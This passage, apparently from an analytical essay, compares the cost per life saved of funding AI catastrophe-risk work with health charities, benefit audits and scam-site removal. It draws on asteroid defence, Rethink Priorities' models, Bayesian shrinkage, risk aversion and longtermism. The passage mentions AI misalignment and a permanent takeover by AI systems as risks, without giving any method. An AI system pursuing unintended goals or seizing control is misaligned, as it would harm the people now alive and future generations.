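Governments spend much less on preventing extinction than these studies would justify. Chevalier (2025) looks at American spending on asteroid defence in *Existential AI risk*, her published reply to Jones. An asteroid could also kill everyone, and the technology for preventing an impact is better understood. In 2022, NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

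She puts the yearly chance of an asteroid destroying all or much of the United States at about 2.4 in a million, and guesses that NASA's work has halved it. Over ten years, that reduces the risk by 12 in a million, which saves about 4,100 of 340 million Americans in expectation. On a generous count the work cost $3 billion, so the government paid about $0.75 million per American life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones would use.

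Low public support doesn't explain the gap. In a 2023 survey, 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it. Chevalier suggests that people may find such small probabilities hard to judge, or may not regard extinction as equal to the sum of all the individual deaths. Lashkari also raises the second possibility. If extinction is less bad than that sum, every study here overstates the benefits of preventing it, though many people would say it is worse.

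However, the $0.75 million is an average, and the value a government puts on a life is reflected in the last dollar it is willing to spend. Chevalier treats the two as equal by assuming that each extra dollar achieves as much as the one before. If the cheapest work came first and the next project would have cost $10 million per life, stopping at $3 billion would be consistent with an ordinary value of life. Her figure shows that governments have spent far less than Jones proposes, but it is weaker evidence of how much people value their survival.

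Her other objection is that no country can keep the benefits for itself. A government that pays for a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first, but preventing extinction saves everyone. If the United States paid the whole bill, its 340 million people would be about 4% of the 8.2 billion saved. At $10 million per life, reducing extinction risk by one basis point is worth $340 billion to Americans. At the same value per life, it is worth only $10 billion to a country of 10 million people, so each country has a reason to wait for a larger one to pay.

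This has a large effect on Jones's result. American GDP is about $28.9 trillion, or $85,000 for each of 340 million people. At the rate his function gives for the first dollar, spending one year's GDP would lower the risk by 0.69 × 0.5%, or 0.35 percentage points. That would save an expected 28 million lives worldwide, at about $1 million each, but only 1.2 million American lives, at about $25 million each. If American lives are worth $10 million each, Jones's first dollar therefore passes only if the United States values each foreign life at at least about $630,000.

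Shulman and Thornley's package avoids this problem because it passes a cost-benefit test that counts only American lives. They see international cooperation as a way to pay for additional measures. By their conservative figures, a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone, but it would be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

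Chevalier thinks free riding could be worse for AI than for asteroids, because AI brings immediate profits. Other countries could rely on American safety research without paying for it, and the spending would not be wasted. But if the United States slows its AI development, others may speed up and take more risks. Spending on restrictions would then have a lower elasticity than spending on research that anyone can use, and could even raise total risk.

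### Passing the test and being the best use of money

The table converts the results into an illustrative cost per life saved, without discounting. Shulman and Thornley's 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk saves an expected 5 million lives worldwide, since the catastrophe they consider would kill 5 billion people. The worldwide asteroid figure covers only the largest asteroids, which are assumed to kill everyone if they hit.

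| Spending | Cost per life, counting everyone | Cost per life, counting only Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley's package, 0.5-point cut | $16,000 | $440,000 |
| Asteroid defence, from Chevalier's figures | $51,000 | $750,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley's package, 0.1-point cut | $80,000 | $2.2 million |
| First dollar in Jones's model | $1 million | $25 million |

If everyone counts, all four pass easily at $10 million per life, and all four do worse than the health charities at $5,000.

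Both spending proposals fall short of the health charities in lives saved per dollar. With $400 billion, the charities would save 80 million lives, if they could absorb that much at the same cost per life. To match that, Shulman and Thornley's package would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by 1.6 percentage points, out of a total risk for the decade of about 1.85%. Removing all of Jones's 1% risk would save 82 million lives in expectation, which the charities could do for $410 billion. Spending 1% of American GDP a year for ten years would cost about $2.9 trillion, seven times as much per life as the charities even if it removed the risk completely.

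A finance ministry may have good reasons to ignore this comparison. It raises money from its own citizens, and most of them expect nearly all of it to be spent on them. The realistic alternative to a safety programme is often lower taxes or a safer road, and $10 million per life is a sensible standard for comparing the programme with either. The funder doesn't have to favour one country's citizens, and if she can give anywhere in the world, she can't answer her question with a favourable cost-benefit ratio.

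Passing a cost-benefit test also doesn't settle the choice between work on catastrophic risk and work on present harms, because much of the work on present harms passes too. Any programme passes if it costs less than $10 million per life-equivalent. These include the review of the Dutch benefit system, at $116,000 under favourable assumptions, and Australia's removal of scam websites, at $1.05 million to $2.3 million. If both kinds of work pass and the budget can't cover everything, the ranking depends on the cost per life-equivalent. The $10 million figure doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for both.

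At $16,000 per life, the catastrophe package costs less than all the present-harm estimates, though only slightly less than the most favourable version of the Dutch review, at $19,000. At $80,000, it costs the same as trauma therapy for content moderators. Jones's estimate for the first dollar spent, $1 million per life, is about the same as the figure for removing scam websites and much higher than the figure for the therapy.

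Counting only citizens changes this ranking, because a country keeps nearly all the gains from correcting its benefit system or protecting its bank customers. If the catastrophe package cuts the risk by 0.1 points, it costs $2.2 million per American life saved, no better than a website-removal programme with Australia's costs. A government that cared only about its own people could reasonably pay for the fraud work first.

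The government studies are most useful to a funder who wants to change what a government does. Suppose a $1 million campaign has a 1% chance of moving $1 billion of taxpayers' money into a programme that saves a life for every $80,000. In expectation, it moves $10 million and saves 125 lives. The taxpayers lose $10 million, or one life-equivalent if they have average incomes, so the net gain is 124 life-equivalents at about $8,000 each. The same campaign for benefit reviews, at $116,000 per life-equivalent, would gain about 85 at $11,700 each. Both campaigns are close to the health charities in cost per life-equivalent, although neither programme would be if the funder paid for it directly. The cost-benefit test shows whether the taxpayers' money would do more good after the campaign than before it. The 1% chance of success is invented, however, and with a tenth of that chance, each life-equivalent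 would cost ten times as much.

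## Models that compare causes directly, and how they treat doubtful estimates

A donor who can give to any cause needs to compare all her options in one unit, while a government can compare a safety programme with only the other things its taxpayers want. In 2023 Rethink Priorities published a model that estimates how many DALYs another $1,000 would avert if spent on global health, animal welfare or existential risk. At $5,000 per life and 40 DALYs per life-equivalent, the health charities avert 8 DALYs per $1,000.

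### How the simulation works

Users of the model enter the yearly risk of extinction or the cost of a project as a range of possible values, and say how likely each part of the range is. The model draws one value from every range, calculates the result and repeats this 150,000 times. For global health, Rethink Priorities took existing estimates from charity evaluators and added a range around each, because the originals had none.

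For catastrophe projects, the model also randomly picks an outcome in each run. In most runs the project achieves nothing, either because no catastrophe was coming or because one came anyway. In a few runs it prevents extinction, and in a few others it causes extinction. By default, the model counts human life over the next thousand years, so most of the people it counts are not yet born.

The default settings for a large project on AI misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) reportedly gave it a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it did have an effect, the chance was 70% that it would lower the risk and 30% that it would raise it. A harmful project would raise the risk by 30% as much as a successful one would lower it.

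With odds like these, even 150,000 runs are too few. The project would lower the risk in about 2,800 of them. If success lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the project would prevent extinction in only about three runs, and by chance that number could easily be one or six. Rethink Priorities found that when it allowed for a long future, the average result switched between positive and negative each time it ran the model, and became stable only after billions of runs.

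The model also draws each input separately, as if they were unrelated. If projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would have spread fastest through space, their expected value could be hugely negative. Rethink Priorities itself calls the model inadequate for definitive comparisons.

### The AI project beside malaria nets

A later summary of the model describes the AI project as a 0.6% cut in risk for $8 billion to $20 billion. If that means 0.6 percentage points, cutting risk by one basis point costs $133 million to $333 million, not the $1.6 million to $4 million the summary gives. At that cost, $1,000 would avert roughly 100 to 250 DALYs among the 8.2 billion people alive today, 12 to 31 times as many as it would if given to the health charities.

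This assumes that the 0.6% already allows for the project's likely failure. If it is instead what the project achieves when it succeeds, the expected effect is much smaller:

$$0.027\times(0.7-0.3\times0.3)\approx 0.0165$$

The project would then achieve, on average, 1.65% of what it would achieve if it succeeded. A basis point would cost $8 billion to $20 billion, and $1,000 would avert 1.6 to 4.1 DALYs, at most about half as many as the same amount given to the health charities. Anyone quoting a result from the model therefore needs to check whether it already includes the chance of failure.

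Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, the introduction to a series of reports, describes a simpler comparison that counts only the next few generations. It concludes that plausible work on existential risk is probably no more than about ten times as cost-effective as global health. Malaria nets avert 19 DALYs per $1,000, while a project that removes 0.2 basis points of existential risk per $1 billion averts 13, and one that removes 1.6 basis points averts 188.

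Most of those 188 DALYs would be averted for people born later. For people alive today, reducing the risk by 1.6 basis points per $1 billion averts about 52 DALYs per $1,000. That is still nearly three times the figure for nets, but a donor who thinks $1 billion reduces the risk by less than about 0.6 of a basis point should prefer nets.

### Estimates that count only people now alive

In 2018 Gregory Lewis estimated what preventing extinction would be worth to someone who cares only about people already alive. The 7.6 billion people then alive had an average of 32.5 years left, so extinction would take away about 247 billion years of life. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century from all causes, not only AI, spread evenly over the years. He also assumed that spending $1 billion a year would lower that risk by a hundredth, from 1% to 0.99%.

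His model gave a mean cost of $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. But it also estimated that each $1 billion would save about 330,000 years of life in expectation, or about $3,000 per year. A few simulations with very high costs probably raise the mean, as in NunoSempere's model of the AI safety field, so $3,000 is the better figure.

At 40 years per life-equivalent, Lewis's two figures come to $120,000 and $368,000 per life-equivalent. Both are at least 24 times the cost of saving a life through the health charities. The lower figure is almost the same as the favourable estimate for reviewing the Dutch benefit system. Both are well below the average cost of Australia's scam-website removals, which is at least $1.05 million, but within the wide range for removing one more site. Lewis thought preventing extinction was unlikely to be the best use of money for someone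 who counts only people alive today, but that it compared well with extra healthcare spending in rich countries.

One reader replied with a cost of $125 per life. This assumed that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years and that an extra $1 billion would lower that chance to 9.9%. Lewis's inputs give about $130,000 per life, roughly a thousand times as much. The reader's higher risk estimate explains a factor of ten. The remaining factor of a hundred arises because the reader's $1 billion is a single payment that lowers the risk for the whole period, while Lewis's funders pay $1 billion every year for a century.

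The Oxford Prioritisation Project calculated how far £10,000 would have to lower the risk to do as much good as malaria nets. Its answer was 0.00000004%, or 4 in 10 billion. With 7.6 billion people at stake, that reduction would save about three lives at roughly £3,300 each, which implies a break-even cost of £2.5 billion per basis point of risk reduction. The Project counted lives rather than years of life, which favours preventing extinction because nets mostly save young children, who have more years left to live.

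The Project used a cost of about $1.8 million for a safety researcher's whole career, according to *quant model for ai safety donations*. At that price, $4.1 billion, the break-even cost of a basis point, would pay for about 2,300 careers. AI safety reportedly came out ahead of anti-poverty work in the Project's model even when counting only people now alive, but this result depends on what a researcher achieves in a career, which nobody has measured. In the *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review*, the Project's members call their models a "moderately useful contribution" and describe a team breakdown that nearly ended the Project.

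### The 2026 model and the fund it directs

In 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a model together with a Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them according to the model's results. The model compares grantmaking funds instead of individual projects. For each fund, staff estimate what the next dollar achieves and how quickly that return falls as the fund receives more money. The results cover every combination of six time periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, and eight attitudes to risk.

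To account for moral disagreement, the new model also scores every fund under 14 worldviews, which differ in how much they value animals, effects in the distant future and avoiding risk. Rethink Priorities gives each worldview a probability of being right, then averages the recommendations of nine methods for settling disagreements between worldviews. It assumes a total budget of $200 million.

Without this averaging, effects more than 500 years away would dominate the result under almost any worldview that gives them some weight. Five of the 14 worldviews, with a combined probability of 30%, give no weight to anything more than a century away. If the budget were split among the worldviews in proportion to their probability, the far future could influence at most 70% of the money.

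The model lowers the value of all work outside AI by 40%, because AI might cause extinction or make today's programmes pointless. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, says he chose 40% after informally asking several people, including some at AI laboratories. The number matters a great deal to a donor who maximises expected value, since raising it to 90% would multiply the value of AI work relative to everything else by six. But Davis says the higher figure would move little extra money to AI. People with some worldviews refuse to bet on projects that will probably fail, however poor the alternatives.

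At launch, about 46% of the money went to animal welfare. Nick Laing, a commenter on the announcement, objected that half the research team had campaigned for animals and that none of them seemed to specialise in global health. He had asked an AI chatbot to rank the researchers' interests. Davis replied that the people on Laing's list were not the main contributors and that the project's leader had begun her career in global health research. He also said that Rethink Priorities published its assumptions because no organisation in the field was unbiased, and asked critics to name the inputs they thought were wrong.

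A specific error would be better evidence of bias than a researcher's background. But publishing the inputs doesn't fully answer Laing, because the team also had to decide which causes to include and how to combine the worldviews. Donors can change the weight on animals in the fund's online tool, but they can't use it to score a cause the team left out.

### Where bias, fraud and labour programmes would fit

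None of these models includes a programme against algorithmic bias, fraud or harm to workers. The 2026 model covers global health, animals and global catastrophes, and Rethink Priorities plans to add funds for climate change and protecting democracy. Rethink Priorities aimed to include at least one fund for each main cause that effective altruists support, and left out areas it lacked the experience to assess. The absence of benefit audits from its recommendations is therefore not evidence that they would score badly.

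The table converts the costs estimated earlier to the 2023 model's unit, assuming 40 DALYs per life-equivalent. The results are illustrative, and the catastrophe figures include only people now alive.

| Work | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI project, if the 0.6% already allows for failure | 100 to 250 |
| Health charities | 8 |
| AI project, if the 0.6% does not allow for failure | 1.6 to 4.1 |
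| Trauma therapy for content moderators | 0.5 |
| Review of the Dutch benefit system, favourable case | 0.34 |
| Preventing extinction, Lewis's estimate | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| One more scam-website removal | 0.03 to 0.7 |

In the favourable case, the Dutch review has an 80% chance of achieving nothing and a 20% chance of preventing $860 million of losses, so a proper entry in the model would draw success or failure in each run instead of using this one figure. To allow for doubt about which case is right, the model could use the favourable assumptions in half the runs and the unfavourable ones in the other half. The average would then be about 0.17 DALYs per $1,000, or $230,000 per life-equivalent.

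In the 2026 model, nearly all the benefit would fall in the first ten years, so it would count in full under worldviews that ignore the distant future. The entry would also need an estimate of how quickly returns fall, because the second system a funder reviews will probably be less promising than the first. The 40% cut would need more thought. It makes sense for a programme that advanced AI could make obsolete, but a team that audits automated decisions may have more to do as governments automate more of them.

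### Pulling a noisy estimate back towards the ordinary

Holden Karnofsky's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011) argues that a rough estimate of an enormous benefit deserves less trust than a solid estimate of a modest one. It compares a restaurant with three reviews that average 5 stars to one with 200 reviews that average 4.75. Most people would choose the second. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handles the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's overall average (3.66 at the time). That method would give the first restaurant a score of 3.97 and the second 4.70.

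For charities, Karnofsky starts with a prior, which is a view of how much good such projects usually do before anyone studies this one. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a bell curve, the adjusted estimate is

$$\frac{m/\sigma_p^2+x/\sigma_e^2}{1/\sigma_p^2+1/\sigma_e^2}$$

Here *m* is the centre of the prior, *σₚ* its standard deviation, *x* the new estimate and *σₑ* the standard deviation of its error. The adjustment hardly changes a precise estimate but moves a very noisy one close to the prior. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell.

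If the prior is centred on zero and the error is as large as the estimate, a bigger estimate can have a smaller adjusted value. With a prior standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 to about 0.01. This is Karnofsky's answer to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an unimaginably large number of people if he doesn't get it. On his account, the threat deserves less attention as the number of people threatened grows.

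The funder can apply the same formula to her $1 million. At a 5% risk, an elasticity of 0.01 and spending of $1 billion, catastrophe work saves an expected 4,100 lives. The health charities save 200, and the benefit review gains 8.6 life-equivalents in the favourable case. In this illustration, the prior is centred on zero, and the error equals the estimate for catastrophe work and the benefit review, and is a quarter of the estimate for the health charities.

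| Standard deviation of the prior, in lives per $1 million | Catastrophe work | Health charities | Benefit review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 160 | 8.5 |
| 200 | 9.7 | 188 | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | 230 | 200 | 8.6 |

With the narrowest prior, catastrophe work falls from first place to last. It overtakes the review once the prior's standard deviation passes about 190, and it overtakes the health charities at about 930. So a funder can get any of these rankings by choosing a suitable prior, and she has no list of similar projects to calculate the right one from. Karnofsky admits that priors for charities are hard to justify. He also believes that BeerAdvocate once used a stronger prior, and that little-known beers overtook the famous ones when the site weakened it.

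Some priors are too narrow to be credible. A prior with a standard deviation of 100 implies that a programme saving 3,300 lives per $1 million is practically impossible. Yet 80,000 Hours estimates that childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa could have saved lives at about that rate in the 2000s.

A prior that expresses uncertainty in multiples reduces high estimates less severely. If the typical project saves 10 lives per $1 million, and both the prior and the estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten, the middle estimate for catastrophe work falls from 4,100 to about 200. That is about the same as the figure for the health charities and still more than 20 times the figure for the review, so the adjustment doesn't make the review the better choice.

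Shrinking can also count the same doubt twice. Hazem deliberately chose a low guess for what safety research achieves, so a funder who shrinks his result may be repeating a correction he already made. She has more reason to shrink an estimate she picked because it was the highest of several. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains why the option with the highest estimate usually turns out worse than estimated, even when each estimate is unbiased. If ten projects are all worthless and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will still average about 1.5. This applies equally to a funder who picks the most promising of ten benefit audits.

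### Giving unlikely successes less weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility, which lets a cautious person give an unlikely success less weight than expected value does. A simple version raises the probability of success to a power *k*. Setting *k* to 1 gives ordinary expected value, while a *k* of 2 makes a 1% chance count as 0.01%.

On the same assumptions as before, $1 million has about a 1 in 2 million chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill 8.2 billion people. The table treats the health charities' result as certain and the review as having a 20% chance of gaining 43 life-equivalents.

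| *k* | Catastrophe work | Health charities | Benefit review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,100 | 200 | 8.6 |
| 1.1 | 960 | 200 | 7.3 |
| 1.5 | 2.9 | 200 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 200 | 1.7 |

The health charities rank above catastrophe work once *k* reaches about 1.2, and the benefit review does at about 1.5, so a modest dislike of failure reverses the ranking.

This calculation applies the caution to the difference the donor makes. Rethink Priorities distinguishes that from caution about the worst states of the world, whoever causes them, and notes that this second kind strengthens the case for preventing catastrophes. For example, suppose the chance of survival is 95% and the funder squares it before multiplying by the 8.2 billion lives. A tiny rise in that chance then counts for 1.9 times as much as in ordinary expected value, so her $1 million is worth about 7,800 lives instead of 4,100. The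 health charities' 200 lives count for about 180, because those people benefit only if no catastrophe follows.

So the funder can't choose between the options on the basis of "risk aversion" alone. If she is afraid of wasting her money, she should favour the health charities, but if she is afraid of human extinction, she should favour catastrophe work. Most people probably have both fears. The fear of wasting money is harder to defend as a way to help others, though, because the people at risk have no reason to care whether her grant was the one that made the difference.

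She may also dislike acting on probabilities she can't estimate confidently, which is called ambiguity aversion. She could then judge each option by the lowest effectiveness she finds credible. At an elasticity of 0.0001, her $1 million saves 41 lives through catastrophe work, compared with about 0.06 life-equivalents through the review in its unfavourable case. The health charities remain far ahead of both, at roughly 200. If she thinks catastrophe work could credibly achieve nothing, the review ranks above it, unless she thinks the same of the review.

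The possibility of harm lowers the project's value further. With the reported settings for the AI project in the 2023 model, the expected benefit is nearly eight times the expected harm, so a funder would have to weight harm nearly eight times as heavily as benefit to reject the project outright. Under most of the risk-averse weightings that Rethink Priorities tried, the project reportedly had a negative value.

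### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another response to Pascal's mugging is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. If the funder ignores chances smaller than 1 in a million, she treats her 1 in 2 million chance of preventing a catastrophe as zero, and the benefit review has the higher expected value. At a threshold of 1 in 10 million, she would count the full 4,100 lives.

The journalist Dylan Matthews raised a related objection, doubting that anyone could tell whether an AI-risk charity lowered the risk by one minuscule amount or by another many times smaller. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) replies that people who worry about AI mostly agree that arguments from minuscule probabilities are shaky, and rarely rely on them. A 1% chance of catastrophe is not minuscule, and many people insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that in any given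 year.

The chance that one donor's money prevents the catastrophe is still tiny, even when the catastrophe is fairly likely. But applying a threshold to each donor separately gives strange results. Two donors who each give a laboratory $1 million both ignore what they achieve, while a single donor who gives it $2 million has a 1 in a million chance of preventing the catastrophe and counts the full 8,200 lives, although the laboratory does the same work.

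Applying the threshold to the combined effect of all donors avoids this problem. If returns stayed constant, $1 billion would lower the risk by five basis points, or 1 in 2,000. To match the health charities, it would have to lower the risk by about a quarter of a basis point, or 1 in 41,000. No reasonable threshold would exclude probabilities of this size. Matthews's complaint about precision still applies, though, because no study has shown which figure is closer to what $1 billion of safety work would achieve.

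## How counting future generations changes the answer

So far *N* has included only the 8.2 billion people alive today. An AI catastrophe that killed all of them would also prevent future generations from being born. If the funder counts those lives too, their number can easily outweigh every other input.

### Adding future people to the formula

Let *F* be the number of future people for each person alive today, and *w* the weight the funder gives each of them compared with a living person. The break-even probability becomes

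$$p^{*}=\frac{S}{e\,N\,(1+wF)\,c}$$

If she gives the future ten times the weight of the present, *wF* is 10 and the break-even probability falls by a factor of 11. The table is illustrative and keeps the earlier assumptions of $1 billion in spending and a $5,000 alternative.

| Weighted future people per living person | *e* = 0.01 | *e* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24% | 24% |
| 1 | 0.12% | 12% |
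| 10 | 0.022% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.00024% | 0.024% |
| 12,000 (100 trillion people) | 0.00002% | 0.002% |

*wF* can be large even if the funder gives each future person little weight, as long as it expects enough of them. If it expects 100 trillion people and gives each a thousandth of the weight of a living person, *wF* is still about 12.

Discounting by date has a much stronger effect. With 10 billion births a century and a discount of 1% a year, even an endless future counts for only 10 billion people, so *wF* is about 1.2.

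### The case for strong longtermism

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future. They compare a generous estimate of the good a dollar can do in the near future with a cautious estimate of the good it can do for the far future. Their near-future example is malaria nets, which save one life per $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

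To value the far future, Greaves and MacAskill need to estimate how many lives it will contain. Ten billion lives a century for a million years, about the lifespan of a typical mammal species, comes to 100 trillion (10¹⁴). The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper gives the same expected number for a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴, because even a small chance of settling space or creating conscious digital beings raises the average enormously.

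They then assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. The spending would therefore lower the risk by at least 0.001 percentage points. The table shows what each $100 achieves. The last row, which is not theirs, applies the same assumptions to people alive today.

| People at stake | Lives saved per $100 of AI work | Compared with nets |
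|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion | 40 trillion times as many |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 1 million | 40 million times as many |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 100 | 4,000 times as many |
| 8.2 billion (alive today) | 0.0082 | A third as many |

So on their own figures for risk and effectiveness, AI work loses to malaria nets unless future people count.

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports the AI figures. This matters most on the restricted estimate, where their proposals for further asteroid detection and pandemic preparation both do less good than bed nets. Only the AI example, which has the weakest evidence, still does more good than nets by a wide margin.

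They also say the field's neglect is crucial to their argument. When they wrote, the only major foundation focused on the problem spent under $30 million a year. Manifund's funders expected to give about 60 times as much in 2026, though not all of it for AI. If the good done per dollar has fallen in proportion, the restricted estimate still implies that AI work does about 65 times as much good as nets.

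For AI work to lose the comparison, Greaves and MacAskill have to combine the restricted population with a 0.001% risk and assume that $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk. They consider this combination unreasonable but accept that others disagree. They also concede that the argument fails if future well-being counts for less simply because it comes later, even at a modest rate. They say almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting. Economists are more divided, with 38% of specialists in one survey agreeing that the rate should be zero.

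### If later centuries are just as dangerous

Preventing extinction this century secures a long future only if something else doesn't cause it soon afterwards. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, works out what happens if every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and every century that people survive has the same value, *v*. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

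$$v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i=\frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

For small *r*, this is roughly 1/*r* centuries. A risk of 0.1% per century gives almost a thousand centuries, and a risk of 20% gives four.

Now suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*. The chance of survival rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, which is this century plus the expected later ones, so the gain is

$$fr\times\frac{v}{r}=fv$$

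If the risk of extinction is the same in every century, removing all of this century's risk is worth one century of human life, whether that risk is 2% or 20%. A higher risk means there is more to remove now, but it also shortens the future that would be saved. Someone who thinks extinction is very likely in every century therefore can't claim that preventing it now would save a vast future.

If the risk stays at 20% a century and 10 billion people live in each century, *N* is 50 billion, about six times the living population. Greaves and MacAskill's $100 would then save 0.05 lives, which is twice as many as the same money spent on nets would save, instead of 4,000 times as many.

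If AI were the only danger and posed the same risk in every century, *p* for the century would equal *r*, and a dollar would save *e* × *v*/*S* lives whatever the risk. The funder would therefore no longer need a forecast. With spending of $1 billion a year, or $100 billion over the century, saving a life would cost $1,000 at an elasticity of 0.01, $10,000 at 0.001 and $100,000 at 0.0001. The elasticity alone would determine whether catastrophe work did more good than the health charities.

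More optimistic assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. In *High risk, low reward*, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth only 4.5 times the value of the present century, even if the value of each century grows with the square of time. Without growth, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth just over half the value of the present century.

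The usual reply is that humanity has acquired destructive technologies before learning to manage them, and will be much safer if it survives this "time of perils". The table gives Thorstad's values for a 10% cut in this century's 20% risk, as multiples of the value of the present century.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
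| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(One passage in the paper gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula gives 16.) The reply therefore has to assume that the dangerous period is short and that the risk then falls to a small fraction of 1% per century and stays there. Thorstad doubts both. The hope that humanity will become wiser doesn't explain how the risk would fall so far. In an economic model where richer societies buy more safety, the danger comes from consumption, but most people who fear extinction blame technology. Thorstad does not assess the version of the reply most relevant here, in which advanced AI ends the dangerous period by managing all the other risks.

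His result also holds only if we are quite confident that the danger will continue. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that humanity will, or won't, survive for a billion years. Suppose the funder gives a 1% chance to the danger ending after this century and the risk then falling to 0.01% per century. That possibility alone adds about 100 centuries to humanity's expected future, compared with the five she gets if the risk stays at 20% per century. She can avoid this conclusion only by ignoring probabilities as large as 1%.

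### Which futures a small cut in risk makes possible

Vasco Grilo doubts that a reduction in near-term extinction risk should be multiplied by the average value of the future. He illustrates the usual method with a reduction of 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar, or about $460 million per basis point, which is the median of the funding thresholds he has collected. Multiplying this reduction by an expected 1.40 × 10⁵² future lives gives 3.04 × 10³⁹ lives saved per dollar.

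The multiplication assumes that preventing extinction makes every surviving future more likely in the same proportion, including the few enormous ones that account for nearly all of the average value. Grilo expects most of the probability removed from extinction to go to futures only slightly better than extinction. For example, a project that prevents extinction in 2049 may only delay it until 2050.

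Applying his objection to the formula means multiplying *wF* by the share of the prevented extinction risk that goes to long futures. If that share is 1 in 10,000, a future of 100 trillion people adds only 10 billion to *N*, and the break-even probability falls from 0.24% to 0.11% instead of to almost zero.

Grilo's mathematical illustration excludes too much. He supposes that a project's effect on the probability of a future shrinks exponentially with the number of lives in it. At the rate he uses, the effect is already negligible for a future of 1,000 lives, so the calculation would also exclude the 8.2 billion people alive today.

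One reader replied by imagining a new risk with a 1% chance of ending everything immediately and no other effect. Removing it would restore 1% of the future's expected value, however large that is. Grilo accepts this but thinks that removing such an instantaneous risk would be practically impossible. When a risk is spread over time, he expects a project to make it only incrementally shorter and less severe, which need not make a very long future much more likely. AI work could resemble either case. A permanent method for controlling AI could make a long future much more likely, but if one dangerous system is stopped, the next may still cause the catastrophe.

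### How fast influence fades

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) assumes instead that our influence fades at a steady rate. He compares $1 million for public health, which he expects to produce 10,000 QALYs, with $1 million for reducing existential risk, and counts the second grant's benefits only from 1,000 years from now. Every year after that, some event may wipe out the difference the second grant made. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation it saved, or another intelligent species could have evolved in humanity's place if humanity had died out.

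If humanity spreads through space, the grant for reducing existential risk does more good as long as the yearly chance of such an event is below about 0.0135%, according to the Global Priorities Institute's summary. Tarsney considers that rate towards the high end of what is plausible. But on some views of how the future will go, his result depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

If people stay on Earth and the same rate of 0.0135% a year applies, an effect lasts 7,400 years on average. With 10 billion births a century, about 740 billion people would be born in that time, roughly 90 times the number alive today. At an elasticity of 0.01, catastrophe work would break even with the health charities at a probability of about 0.0027% a year. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100, or about 0.005% a year, is higher, so catastrophe work would do more good even on their forecast.

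### People who would never exist

On person-affecting views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. Nobody is worse off for never having been born, so failing to create future people is no loss. Extinction is still terrible for the 8.2 billion people it kills, but *wF* is zero and the break-even probability returns to 0.24%.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that, unlike an asteroid strike, a permanent takeover by AI systems, or by a dictator who controlled them, might still leave an enormous future population. Preventing the takeover would then improve future lives instead of adding more of them. By the same reasoning, even someone who expects the future to be bad overall, and so has no reason to prolong it, has a reason to make it less bad.

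Suppose that two-fifths of the catastrophe risk is of this kind, that 100 trillion people would live either way, and that a takeover would reduce the value of each life by 1%. The loss from a takeover would equal a trillion lives. Averaging this with the extinction cases gives an effective *N* of about 400 billion and lowers the break-even probability to 0.005%. The 1% is invented. The answer also depends on whether AI systems can have lives that go well or badly, because much of that population might be digital. Under the strictest person-affecting views, two futures with different people in them can't be compared, which rules out the calculation. Greaves and MacAskill find such views implausible because they don't allow these comparisons.

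### Lasting gains from fairer systems

A fair comparison also has to count how present-harm work affects later generations. Greaves and MacAskill leave out the long-run effects of malaria nets. They admit that nets could be the best way to improve the far future, though they think this unlikely. Tarsney lists legal rights, independent courts and better moral values among the changes that might last.

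If the review of the Dutch benefit system, in the favourable case, also led to a legal right that prevented four similar scandals over the next century, its benefit would be five times as large and its cost would fall from $116,000 to about $23,000 per life-equivalent. But if another campaign would have won the same right ten years later, most of the extra benefit would disappear. Tarsney applies the same condition to catastrophe work, where a change matters in the long run only if the world would otherwise have stayed as it was.

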